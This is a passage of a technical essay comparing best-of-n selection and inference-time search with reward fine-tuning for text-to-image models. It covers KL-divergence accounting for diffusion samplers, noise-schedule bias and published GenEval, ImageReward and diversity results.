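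One objection is that gradients only help a model exploit a flawed reward sooner. Clark et al. and Prabhudesai et al. both saw models collapse into producing nearly identical images. Jena et al. prove that pure reward maximization leads to this collapse in principle, since a model gets the highest average reward by producing the top-scoring image every time.

*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) provides the best reply. Its method uses reward gradients to train a model toward p_base × exp(r/β), the RLHF target, instead of toward the highest score. Others are still developing the method (*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching*, 2026). If it works as intended, gradient training and best-of-n can pursue much the same goal, and the remaining question is which reaches it more efficiently.

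Another objection is that some rewards have no gradient. A program that scores a picture 1 if it shows six keys and 0 otherwise doesn't indicate how to improve a picture of five. Clark and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning is more flexible here, but they argue that developers can often find a smooth substitute. For instance, an object detector's confidence scores can rise gradually as a sixth key takes shape.

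The sampling and gradient views also disagree about whether a model should go beyond what its base model would produce. Best-of-n only selects from the base model's images, while training that simply maximizes a reward may eventually produce new ones. That helps if a new image shows the six keys the user wanted, and it hurts if the image scores well only because of a flaw in the reward model. Training toward the RLHF target removes this possibility, because the target assigns zero probability to anything that has zero probability under the base model.

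### Where the views part

The three views are partly compatible. For example, best-of-n could help diffusion models as much as it helps language models, beam search could help token-based image models even more, and gradient training could outperform both. But the views lead to different predictions on four questions.

| Question | Sampling view | Token view | Gradient view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does distance from the base model mean the same thing for images? | Yes for best-of-n, because its KL depends only on ranks | Yes for token-based models; no clear prediction for diffusion | No; the usual KL penalty behaves differently in diffusion |
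| Do direct comparisons on images repeat the language result? | Yes; best-of-n should match or beat reward fine-tuning | Partly; token-based models should gain more from search than diffusion models do | Only when the rival is reinforcement learning |
| What do reward gradients add? | Speed, but also a greater risk of exploiting the reward | Nothing essential, since token-based models can improve without them | Much cheaper training, and images that sampling would rarely find |
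| Can a verifier judge unfinished images? | Yes, well enough to improve on best-of-n | Not well enough for search in diffusion to pay | Poorly while they are very noisy |

In text, every token the KL penalty covers is part of the answer. Jena and colleagues note that a diffusion model's penalty covers the whole denoising path, although only the end of the path is an image. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues argue that the standard penalty generally leads a diffusion model to the wrong distribution. If they are right, giving an image model and a language model the same KL budget does not make their results comparable.

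A fair test would give best-of-n and fine-tuning the same base model and reward, count the compute each uses, and judge quality with a separate measure. Singhal and colleagues report that best-of-4 beat fine-tuned models, as the sampling view predicts. But those models had not learned from reward gradients, so the result is little evidence against the gradient view.

Because best-of-n has diminishing returns, the number of images it needs to match gradient training could show how much the training adds. Suppose gradient training raised the average reward by 3.2 standard deviations of the base model's scores. If those scores followed a bell curve, best-of-n would need almost 1,000 images per prompt to match that gain. Matching a gain of one standard deviation would take only about four, and few developers would train a model just to avoid generating the extra images. In either case, researchers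 would also need to check that people preferred the higher-scoring images.

**Unfinished images.** Clark and colleagues warn that clean-image estimates are blurry at high noise levels and unlike the images most scoring models were trained on. Their training method avoids this problem by scoring only finished images, as does simple best-of-n. If scoring models can't judge unfinished images, best-of-n would be unaffected, but Feynman-Kac steering would lose much of its advantage. Riise and colleagues also complete every candidate before scoring it, so their beam search does not show that a verifier can judge an unfinished image, even one made of tokens.

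## Continuous latents: how far has an image model moved?

Researchers often compare best-of-n with RLHF on text by plotting reward against KL divergence from the base model. The method with the higher curve gains more reward for the same amount of change. Drawing this plot for images requires the KL of both methods. The KL of best-of-n is even simpler to work out for images than for text, but no one can compute the KL of a fine-tuned diffusion model exactly.

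### The distance for best-of-n

Language models can write the same answer twice, so the formula KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound for them. Beirami and colleagues show how loose this bound can be, using a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. At most, best-of-n returns the good output every time, which doubles its probability. The KL therefore stays below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and grows without limit as n increases.

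For long answers, the error is usually tiny. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 64 samples and no answer more likely than one in a million, the error is at most about 0.008 nats.

Diffusion models practically never produce the same latent twice, and most reward models output continuous scores. Mroueh proved that the formula is exact for continuous scores if no two different outputs share a score. Images can't strictly meet this condition, since a reward model reduces hundreds of thousands of pixel values to one number, but the derivation from ranks works as long as two randomly drawn images almost never tie. Best-of-64 with a continuous reward model therefore moves an image model by 3.17 nats on every prompt, whatever the base model and reward.

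The exception is a verifier that only passes or fails an image. Suppose a share p of the base model's images pass. Best-of-n picks at random among the candidates that pass, so passing images become more common but keep their relative probabilities. Even if every returned image passes, each is only 1/p times as likely as it was under the base model, so the KL cannot exceed ln(1/p). For p = 0.25, the limit is ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

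| n | Returned images that pass | Actual KL (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 99% | 1.32 | 1.84 |
| 64 | almost 100% | 1.39 | 3.17 |

At n = 64 the formula gives more than twice the true KL. A vision-language model that grades images from 1 to 10 causes the same problem. Once n is large, best-of-n picks at random among images with the top grade, and drawing more images changes almost nothing.

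No training method can guarantee a pass with a KL below this limit. In *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026) proved that, of all the distributions whose images always score above a chosen floor, the one with the smallest KL is the base model restricted to images above the floor. Its KL is ln(1/p). In the six-key example, p is 20%, so the minimum is 1.61 nats, which is the KL of the perfect counter.

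### From denoising steps to images

We can also easily measure how far fine-tuning has moved a language model by adding up the KL over its tokens. The same sum works for autoregressive image models.

A diffusion sampler discards every latent except the last. The probability of a finished image is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that could have led to it, and no formula gives that sum. Fan and colleagues therefore penalized every step instead in DPOK, their reinforcement learning method.

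With a stochastic sampler, the network predicts the center of each step's bell curve, and the sampler fixes its variance, σ². The KL between the tuned and base models' curves is

(squared distance between the centers) / (2σ²)

If the tuned model moves the center by 0.1 in one coordinate and σ is 0.5, the step adds 0.01/0.5, or 0.02 nats. Adding up the steps and averaging over the tuned model's paths gives the trajectory KL. This is an upper bound on the image KL if both models start from the same noise distribution.

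The bound can be very loose. For example, suppose a sampler has two steps and its "image" is a single number x. The base model draws a latent z from a bell curve centered at 0, then draws x from a bell curve centered at z, both with variance 2. Fine-tuning moves the center of the first curve to 1 and the center of the second to z − 1. Each change adds 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 nats to the trajectory KL, for a total of 0.5. But the second change cancels the first, so x follows a bell curve centered at 0 with variance 4 both before and after fine-tuning, and the image KL is zero.

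In general,

trajectory KL = image KL + average KL between the paths that lead to the same image

*Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (Venkatraman, Jain et al., 2024) uses this identity and notes that the two KLs coincide when the last term is zero. Best-of-n always meets this condition because it selects only on the finished image. It can make an image more common, but it cannot favor one route to that image over another. With a continuous reward, its trajectory KL and image KL are both ln n − (n − 1)/n.

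Fine-tuning changes the sampling steps themselves, so it can increase trajectory KL by changing the path to an image without changing the image. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the standard penalty for this reason. It also shows that an ideally fine-tuned model would reach each image by the same mix of paths as the base model, so none of its trajectory KL would come from such changes. Real training only approximates that ideal.

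The main result from text is that RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. If an image experiment found the same pattern using trajectory KL, detours that don't change the final image could account for part of the excess. They can't explain the excess in text, because the penalty there covers only what the reader sees.

### Deterministic samplers and added noise

The per-step measure fails for deterministic samplers, which many people use to generate images. These samplers have σ = 0, so the formula divides by zero, and even a tiny change to the network makes the trajectory KL infinite. The image KL can still be small. Suppose the base model turns a starting number z, drawn from a bell curve centered at 0, into the image x = z, and the tuned model turns it into x = −z. Because the bell curve is symmetric, both models produce the same distribution of images, so the image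 KL is zero even though the trajectory KL is infinite.

Reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by training with a stochastic sampler. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues describe how to convert a deterministic sampler into a stochastic one. At each step, the stochastic sampler adds noise of any chosen strength and a correction that steers the latent back toward regions where the model's latents are common. The correction grows with the variance of the noise. For the base model, the two samplers match exactly only with infinitely many small steps.

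Real samplers take a limited number of steps, and deterministic and noisy samplers then give different results. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues measured this with HPSv2, a model of human preferences. The base model scored 17.89 with the deterministic sampler and 16.19 with the noisy one. After the strongest fine-tuning with their method, Adjoint Matching, the scores were 24.49 and 24.95, a gain of 6.6 points without noise and 8.8 with it. Sheng and colleagues also found a smaller gain without noise, using ImageReward.

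Passaro and colleagues describe a family of newer methods that avoid step probabilities. These methods add noise to a finished image, measure the network's error in removing it, and use that error in place of the image's probability. They are popular because they train much faster, up to about 50 times faster in some reports. Their penalty is the squared difference between the tuned and base networks' predictions on the noised images, with weights that developers choose by rule of thumb. This penalty is even harder to interpret as a KL than DPOK's sum.

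### The starting-noise bias

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues identified another problem, which would remain even if training worked perfectly. A fine-tuned diffusion model normally draws its starting noise from the same distribution as the base model. KL-regularized training can change what the model does with each starting noise, but not how often each one comes up.

It therefore reweights and rescales the images separately for each starting noise, while the RLHF target does so across all images at once. A noise that usually leads to good images gets the same total probability as one that never does. The size of the error depends on how strongly the starting noise determines the image.

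In the six-key example with β = 0.72, the exponential factor was about four, and the target was to raise the share of correct images from 20% to 50%. The table shows what perfect training would achieve in three cases, all with a base model share of 20%.

| What the starting noise determines | Six-key images after training |
|---|---|
| Everything: 20% of noises always give six keys, and the rest never do | 20% |
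| Something: half the noises give six keys 40% of the time, and the rest never do | 36% |
| Nothing: every noise gives six keys 20% of the time | 50% |

The first row describes a deterministic sampler. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that this kind of training has no effect on such a sampler. Language models don't have the bias because they don't begin with a random latent. Best-of-n doesn't have it either, because rejecting an image also rejects the noise it came from.

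Adjoint Matching removes the bias by making the last row true during training. It adds so much noise in the early steps that the final image no longer depends on the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this noise schedule "memoryless". Let time t run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image. For a common type of flow model, the variance of the added noise per unit of time is then 2(1 − t)/t, which is 18 at t = 0.1, 2 at t = 0.5 and 0.22 at t = 0.9. The variance is infinite at t = 0, so implementations have to shift the schedule slightly.

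Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that only the memoryless schedule lets users switch to any other sampler after training, including a deterministic one that adds no noise, and still sample from the RLHF target. For diffusion models, this schedule corresponds to an older sampler, DDPM. Fan and colleagues framed DPOK around DDPM, so it should have less of the bias than a method that adds a constant amount of noise.

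The paper's formulas also imply that the trajectory KL depends on the amount of noise. For a given difference between two networks' predictions, a step adds the least KL at the memoryless noise level. It adds about three times as much with a tenth of that variance, and the amount goes to infinity as the noise disappears. Two studies that use different noise levels could therefore report very different trajectory KLs for the same pair of models.

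Other methods also deal with the bias. Some researchers train a second model to produce better starting noise, which adds complexity. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* extends the training loss to other noise schedules, but still relies on the memoryless schedule to guarantee that it reaches the target. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) is closer to best-of-n. It generates images with the base model, accepts or rejects them according to their rewards, and trains on the accepted ones. Because it selects finished images, it implicitly limits the image KL instead of the trajectory KL.

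### Measured trade-offs

Several papers have measured how much fine-tuning for reward reduces diversity or similarity to the base model. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained on ImageReward and used HPSv2 as a separate check. To measure diversity, they averaged DreamSim, an estimate of how different two images look to people, over pairs of images for the same prompt. The table gives their results with the deterministic sampler. The reward multiplier λ plays the role of 1/β. DRaFT-1 is a version of Clark and colleagues' gradient method and has no KL penalty.

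| Model | HPSv2 score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 2,500 | 24.1 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 24.5 | 37.2 |
| DRaFT-1 | 24.4 | 27.4 |

The last two models have almost the same preference score, but the one trained with Adjoint Matching is much more diverse. The values of λ are surprisingly large. At λ = 12,500, an image that scores just 0.01 higher on ImageReward than another should become e¹²⁵ times as likely relative to it. A model that reached this target would produce practically the same top-scoring image every time. The trained model kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity, so it must have stopped far short of the target. The theorem about the memoryless schedule describes where training would eventually lead, but we can't tell much from λ alone about how far a given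 run has moved.

Jena and colleagues plotted reward against a KL estimate for two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL. They trained with penalty weights from 0.1 to 50, and each run took 32 GPU-hours. SDXL produced good images at a weight of 10, while the smaller model broke down at such values and did best at 0.1. As written, their penalty is the squared difference between the networks' noise predictions. It isn't divided by 2σ², so it isn't in nats. The curves can show how one model responds to a stronger penalty, but they can't be plotted on the same axis as best-of-n.

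Jena and colleagues also argue that a uniform KL penalty suits diffusion poorly. The early steps settle an image's overall structure, they reason, so a model should stay closest to its base there to preserve diversity. They tested this by using mostly the base model for the early steps and mostly the fine-tuned model for the later ones. This gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than varying the KL penalty did.

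*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does something similar during training. It gives the reward less weight in early steps and leaves the KL penalty at full strength. Without this discount, the model eventually reached a higher aesthetic score, but its diversity and fit to the prompts dropped sharply.

In another experiment, each method could call the aesthetic scorer only a limited number of times, and all the methods used a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning reached an average score of 6.63 with a diversity of 0.44, and an earlier gradient method reached 7.49 with 0.32. A version of the new method reached 7.87 with 0.54, the highest on both measures. A KL penalty evidently doesn't put different training methods on the same trade-off curve between reward and diversity.

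Venkatraman and colleagues show that a trained model can miss its target even on a simple problem. Their base model generates points in 25 clusters, and the reward rules out all but nine of them. Reinforcement learning without a penalty collapsed onto too few clusters, and with a tuned penalty it still sampled inaccurately. Because the reward is pass/fail, best-of-n would approach the correct distribution as n grew. If the clusters are equally common, that distribution's KL divergence from the base model is ln(25/9), or about 1.02 nats.

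Passaro and colleagues measured change in the images directly. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the requested objects, colors, counts and positions. They compared models that had reached the same score of 0.95, up from 0.63 for the base model. The base model's DreamSim diversity was 0.302, and existing methods reduced it to between 0.095 and 0.184. Raising the KL penalty preserved more diversity, but if the penalty was too high, the model no longer reached 0.95.

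Their own method adds a reward that depends on the whole set of generated images. In one version, an image gets a higher reward if its latent is far from the tuned model's other latents and close to the base model's. Three versions of the method retained a diversity of 0.20 to 0.22.

The paper also reports drift, which it measures by comparing the statistics of 64 images from each model for every prompt. Two batches of 64 images from the base model would also differ by chance, and the main results don't report by how much. The drift scores are therefore more useful for ranking the models than for judging how far any of them has moved.

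None of these five papers includes best-of-n in its main comparisons. As a rough calculation, if GenEval were strictly pass/fail and the base model had a 63% chance on every prompt, best-of-3 would reach 95% with a KL divergence of only 0.29 nats from the base model. The true divergence would be higher, because real prompts vary and best-of-n can't help with those the base model never gets right. But an average score of 0.95 could require very little change on the easy prompts. Zhai and colleagues do plot reward against diversity for inference-time methods, but their main comparisons leave out fine-tuned models.

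### What an equal-distance comparison would need

A comparison at equal image KL would need upper and lower bounds on the fine-tuned model's KL. The trajectory KL provides an upper bound, which is usually tightest with memoryless noise. The reward scores provide a lower bound, because replacing each image with its score cannot increase the KL between two models, a general principle that Mroueh's proof also uses. Suppose 60% of a fine-tuned model's images score above the base model's 99th percentile. The image KL must then be at least 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.99), or about 2.1 nats, which is also the KL of best-of-21.

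The two limits could easily be too far apart to be useful. A latent contains thousands of numbers, and small changes to them add up. If fine-tuning moves each of 10,000 coordinates by 0.01 in a step where σ is 0.1, that step alone adds 50 nats to the trajectory KL. Best-of-n would need more than 10²² images to reach a KL that large. A researcher who knew only that a model's KL was between 2 and 50 nats could not tell which n to compare it with.

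Even an exact image KL would be of limited use. An imperceptible change in brightness could add many nats if it affected every pixel. Gao and colleagues warn that a switch in spelling can have a similar effect in text. A KL budget gives that change the same weight as a loss of variety that users would notice immediately.

A more informative test would add best-of-n to the comparison Passaro and colleagues made, matching the methods on reward and then measuring the images. Both methods would need the same base model, reward and sampler. Best-of-16 would have to generate 1,024 images per prompt to leave 64 for judging diversity. Researchers should also compare two separate batches from the base model, to show how much drift arises by chance, and report results for easy and hard prompts separately. Best-of-n should do well at moderate rewards, because it comes close to the largest possible reward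 gain for its KL and changes the distribution only by favoring higher-reward images. Matching the rewards of the strongest fine-tuned models might require generating impractically many images.

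## Best-of-n against reward fine-tuning in image experiments

The sampling view predicts that keeping the best of several images will work about as well as fine-tuning the model on the same reward. Several studies compare selection with fine-tuning, and selection usually does well. But most of them used different rewards for the two methods or started from different base models.

### Best-of-4 against published models

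Singhal and colleagues report that "even naive best-of-n with 4 particles outperforms fine-tuned models", where a particle is one of the images generated together. They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and the larger SDXL, using ImageReward to pick the best image.

The comparison used fine-tuned versions of these models that other researchers had already published. The fine-tuned version 1.4 was trained with DDPO, a reinforcement learning method. Its reward measured how well an image fit the prompt, using the vision-language model LLaVA. The fine-tuned version 1.5 and SDXL were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other, without a separate reward model.

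| Model | GenEval | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, base | 0.441 | 0.234 | 0.245 |
| SD 1.4, DDPO | 0.437 | 0.263 | 0.241 |
| SD 1.4, best-of-4 | 0.546 | 0.800 | 0.256 |
| SD 1.5, base | 0.448 | 0.187 | 0.245 |
| SD 1.5, DPO | 0.467 | 0.343 | 0.255 |
| SD 1.5, best-of-4 | 0.524 | 0.737 | 0.265 |
| SDXL, base | 0.557 | 0.871 | 0.289 |
| SDXL, DPO | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.296 |
| SDXL, best-of-4 | 0.635 | 1.236 | 0.296 |

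The ImageReward scores are weak evidence about selection versus training, because best-of-4 selected images by ImageReward and none of the fine-tuned models had trained on it. GenEval and HPSv2 are fairer tests because neither side optimized for them. Best-of-4 clearly won on GenEval for all three base models, and it won or tied on HPSv2.

The fine-tuned models used for comparison were also weak. The DDPO model did no better than its own base model on GenEval, and DPO added only about 0.02. The experiment therefore shows that picking the best of four images with a good reward model beats these particular downloaded models, but not what training on ImageReward would have achieved. Sheng and colleagues did train on it and gained 0.71 with a stochastic sampler, while best-of-4 gained between 0.37 and 0.57 here. The prompts and settings differed, but a model trained on ImageReward would probably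 have closed most of the gap in that column.

### Two routes to a high GenEval score

Xie and colleagues selected from a much larger pool of 2,048 images per prompt. Their judge was a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, which they trained to output "yes" or "no" depending on whether an image matches its prompt. They trained it on about two million images for GenEval-style prompts, labeled by GenEval's own scoring program. At inference, the images competed in a knockout tournament. An image with a "yes" beat one with a "no", and the judge's confidence decided the remaining matches.

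This judge is in effect a learned copy of the benchmark's scorer. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GenEval's detection program itself as a training reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its reinforcement learning method generates a group of images for each prompt and scores them. It then subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average images more probable. The reward gives partial credit, so if a prompt asks for six keys, a picture of five earns 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

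Both teams kept GenEval's test prompts out of their training data. The table shows their results and those of Xie and colleagues, who tested the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5, presumably with the same number of images.

| GenEval category | SD 1.5 | SD 1.5 with selection | SANA-1.5 | SANA-1.5 with selection | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
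| Two objects | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colors | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Color of each object | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The models started from very different scores but finished close together, SANA at 0.96 with selection and Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 0.95 with training. Selection removed 79% of SANA's errors, and training removed 86% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's. Neither team tried the other method on its own model, so we can't tell how much of the difference in error reduction comes from the method.

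Before selection, Xie and colleagues had already fine-tuned SANA on 144,291 images that passed GenEval's scoring program, which raised its starting score from 0.72 to 0.81. The 0.96 therefore reflects both that training and the selection that followed.

The same weights can have different starting scores. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to a GenEval score of 0.95, but they reported an initial score of 0.24 rather than 0.63, probably because they generated images without classifier-free guidance. A study that compares selection with training has to fix such settings as well as the weights. Otherwise, researchers may credit a method with a gain that guidance would have produced anyway.

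Training on this reward has also improved since Flow-GRPO. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a later variant, TempFlow-GRPO, with a score of 0.97 after 3,800 training steps, compared with 5,600 steps for Flow-GRPO. Choi and colleagues needed 90 GPU-hours, which they report is 4.6 times less than Flow-GRPO; this implies roughly 410 for Flow-GRPO. At the speed Xie and colleagues report, SANA takes about 2.2 hours on one GPU to generate 2,048 images, and a user would have to spend that time on every prompt. The GPUs were of different types, but after a few hundred prompts training would clearly have used less compute.

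### What the benchmark score leaves out

Liu and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty, and both versions scored 0.95 on GenEval. They then generated images for DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, and scored them with models not used in training. Without the penalty, a measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 and the average ImageReward score fell from 0.87 to 0.44. With the penalty, image quality was almost unchanged at 4.01 and ImageReward rose to 1.03. A high GenEval score therefore doesn't rule out a large loss of quality on other prompts.

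Selection should do less damage than fine-tuning, since every image still comes from the base model, but it offers less protection with 2,048 candidates than with four. A type of flawed image that appears once in a million draws could appear up to once in about 490 selections. Xie and colleagues report only GenEval scores for their selected images, so we can't check whether such flaws became more common.

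Results on T2I-CompBench give some idea of how the two approaches generalize. The benchmark tests whether images have the right colors, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects. Ma and colleagues used ImageReward to choose among 64 images from the generator FLUX.1-dev. Liu and colleagues tested their GenEval-trained model on a later version of the benchmark. The table shows the change in score from each base model.

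| Category | Best-of-64 with ImageReward | Flow-GRPO trained on GenEval-style prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Color | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Shape | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| Texture | +0.11 | −0.01 |
| Spatial relations | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| Number of objects | +0.06 | +0.08 |

Selection improved everything moderately. Training greatly improved spatial relations, which its prompts covered, but did not improve texture, which they left out. Selection used ImageReward, a broad reward, while training used GenEval's narrow one. I would therefore read this more as evidence that the choice of reward can matter as much as the choice of method than as evidence of a general difference between selection and training.

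### The same labels for selection and training

In *Can We Generate Images with CoT?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a better-matched comparison on Show-o, an image model that produces tokens. They generated images for 13,000 prompts in GenEval's style and labeled each image by whether it matched its prompt. They trained a verifier for best-of-20 on 288,000 of these labeled examples. From the same collection, they drew 10,000 pairs, each with one image that matched the prompt and one that didn't, and used them to train Show-o with DPO.

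| Method | Overall | Counting | Position | Color of each object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Best-of-20 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| DPO, one round | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| DPO, two rounds | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| DPO, two rounds, then best-of-20 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Best-of-20 and one round of DPO performed almost equally well, much as the language-model experiments would suggest. The second round put DPO slightly ahead, but it also used new images from the partly trained model, with new labels, and best-of-20 had no such update.

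The overall scores don't show how much results differed by category. Selection was much better at counting, while training was better at positions and at giving each object its own color. The base model got positions right only 11% of the time. If every position prompt had that chance, 20 attempts would include a correct image 90% of the time, yet best-of-20 scored only 0.25. Either the successes came from a few easy prompts, or the verifier often failed to select a correct image. The verifier is probably part of the problem, because selecting with it raised the tuned model's score only from 0.40 to 0.59.

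Stronger training than DPO is also available for such models. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) reports a GenEval score of 0.73 for a token-based model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning. The reward came from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image fits a text. Guo and colleagues reached about the same score by combining DPO with selection.

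### Selecting from a model that has already had training

Ma and colleagues tested whether search still helps after fine-tuning. They took the DPO version of SDXL and searched over the equivalent of 32 images for each DrawBench prompt. On PickScore, a reward model fitted to human choices between images, the base model scored 22.39, the DPO model 22.54, and the DPO model with search 23.54.

Search added far more than DPO did, but the experiment did not test search without DPO. With search alone, the base model might also have reached a PickScore of 23.54. PickScore and two other scores guided the search, and the results report only those three, so they include no independent check on the improvement.

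In a related experiment, Singhal and colleagues applied their Feynman-Kac steering method, with four images at a time, to both the base SDXL model and its DPO version. Steering raised the GenEval score from 0.557 to 0.649 for the base model and from 0.581 to 0.676 for the DPO version, so the advantage from DPO was about the same with steering as without it. On ImageReward, which guided the steering, the steered base model scored higher than the steered DPO version, 1.298 to 1.198.

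In a separate Flow-GRPO run, Liu and colleagues used PickScore as the training reward, and the model's PickScore on DrawBench rose from 22.34 to 23.53. This gain of 1.19 is close to the 1.00 that Ma and colleagues got from searching over 32 images, even though their search was balancing PickScore against two other scores. It is also about eight times the gain from DPO. The base models differ, but this is further evidence that studies comparing selection with a published DPO model use a weak baseline.

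In WebGPT, combining reinforcement learning with selection gave little improvement over selection alone. Combining fine-tuning with selection looks more promising in the image experiments, at least with DPO. But these experiments don't establish whether a tuned image model stays ahead of its base model when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues found that base language models overtook their RL-trained versions after tens or hundreds of attempts. Singhal and colleagues stopped at 4 images and Guo and colleagues at 20, and the tuned models still led on GenEval at those points.

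Fine-tuning often makes a model's images less varied, which gives some reason to expect a crossover at larger n. A direct test would draw several hundred images per prompt from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after Flow-GRPO, and compare how many prompts have at least one image that passes GenEval's program.

### One base model and one reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closest to a matched test in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*. They started every method from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same reward, a model that predicts how attractive people find an image. They measured diversity and used ImageReward as an outside check. The test-time method, DAS, intervenes during denoising, so the experiment compares training against a more sophisticated search than best-of-n. DRaFT is Clark and colleagues' gradient method, and DAV is the method the paper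 proposes.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAS (search only) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with search | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

Search matched DRaFT's aesthetic score, kept all of the base model's diversity, and improved ImageReward, which DRaFT lowered. The ImageReward results for DDPO and DRaFT had large standard deviations (1.01 and 0.64), so their exact values mean little. Lee and colleagues made the comparison fairer to both methods by using the last checkpoint before over-optimization began.

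This is good evidence for inference-time search, but the DAV results favor training. DAV alternates between searching for high-scoring images and training the model on what the search found. The trained model, generating a single image without search, scored higher than the base model did with search. It lost some diversity, though less than DDPO and DRaFT did.

Other recent work carefully controls only one side of the comparison. In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared seven training methods using shared code for rewards and evaluation. They used extra inference compute for more denoising steps, which brought no consistent benefit. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) compared verifiers for best-of-2 through best-of-6. They chose small values of n because commercial image services typically return no more than about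 four images per prompt.

### How far selection can reach

Best-of-n makes any kind of image at most n times as common, so it can't supply images that the base model almost never draws. Even choosing from 2,048 images moves the output distribution only 6.6 nats of KL divergence from the base model's. If the base model draws the right image with probability p, a 95% chance of finding one takes about 3/p images, even with a perfect verifier. That is 29 images when p is 10%, 299 when it is 1%, and about three million when it is one in a million.

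Singhal and colleagues tested selection for a rare output, toxic language, in a diffusion model that generates text. They did this to test how to find dangerous behavior. A separate classifier flagged 1.2% of the base model's texts as toxic, 4.8% with best-of-4 and 8.1% with best-of-8. Best-of-4 achieved a fourfold increase, the most it can, but most texts were still not toxic.

Selection can still raise scores a lot when there are enough images to choose from. Choosing from 2,048 images per prompt raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score on GenEval's position prompts from 0.04 to 0.75. If every image had a 4% chance of success on each of those prompts, a perfect judge would have needed only 34 images per prompt to reach 0.75, and 2,048 would have brought the score to almost 1. So the prompts that still failed must have been ones that the base model almost never gets right, or ones whose images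 the judge scored wrongly.

The limit is more severe when the reward has no natural ceiling. Ma and colleagues raised FLUX's average aesthetic score from 5.79 to 6.38 by choosing among 96 images. If the scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.24. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, DRaFT raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score by 1.82. With the same standard deviation, best-of-n would need tens of trillions of images per prompt to match that gain. Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores may vary more than FLUX's, but even with twice the standard deviation, best-of-n would need almost 10,000 images per prompt.

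Training can go further than best-of-n because its gains compound. Suppose a model learns to imitate best-of-4 perfectly. The chance that one of its images scores below the original model's u-quantile is u⁴, so the chance that the best of four of its images does is u¹⁶, the same as for best-of-16 from the original model. After ten rounds of this, one image from the trained model would be as good as the best of about a million from the original. No real training run imitates its target perfectly, but this compounding is why Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, can say that methods that keep sampling during training explore beyond the original model's distribution.

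Training can also carry a skill from one prompt to another, while selection starts again each time. Liu and colleagues trained a model on prompts for two to four objects and tested it on prompts for five or six. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 48%. (Selection is not hopeless here either. At a 13% success rate on every prompt, a perfect counter would reach 50% with five images.)

Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation at the start of training, however. If every image in a Flow-GRPO group earns the same score, subtracting the group's average leaves zero for each image, so the model has nothing to learn from. A model that never draws six keys can improve only if the reward gives partial credit for getting closer to six, or if training on easier prompts teaches it to count.

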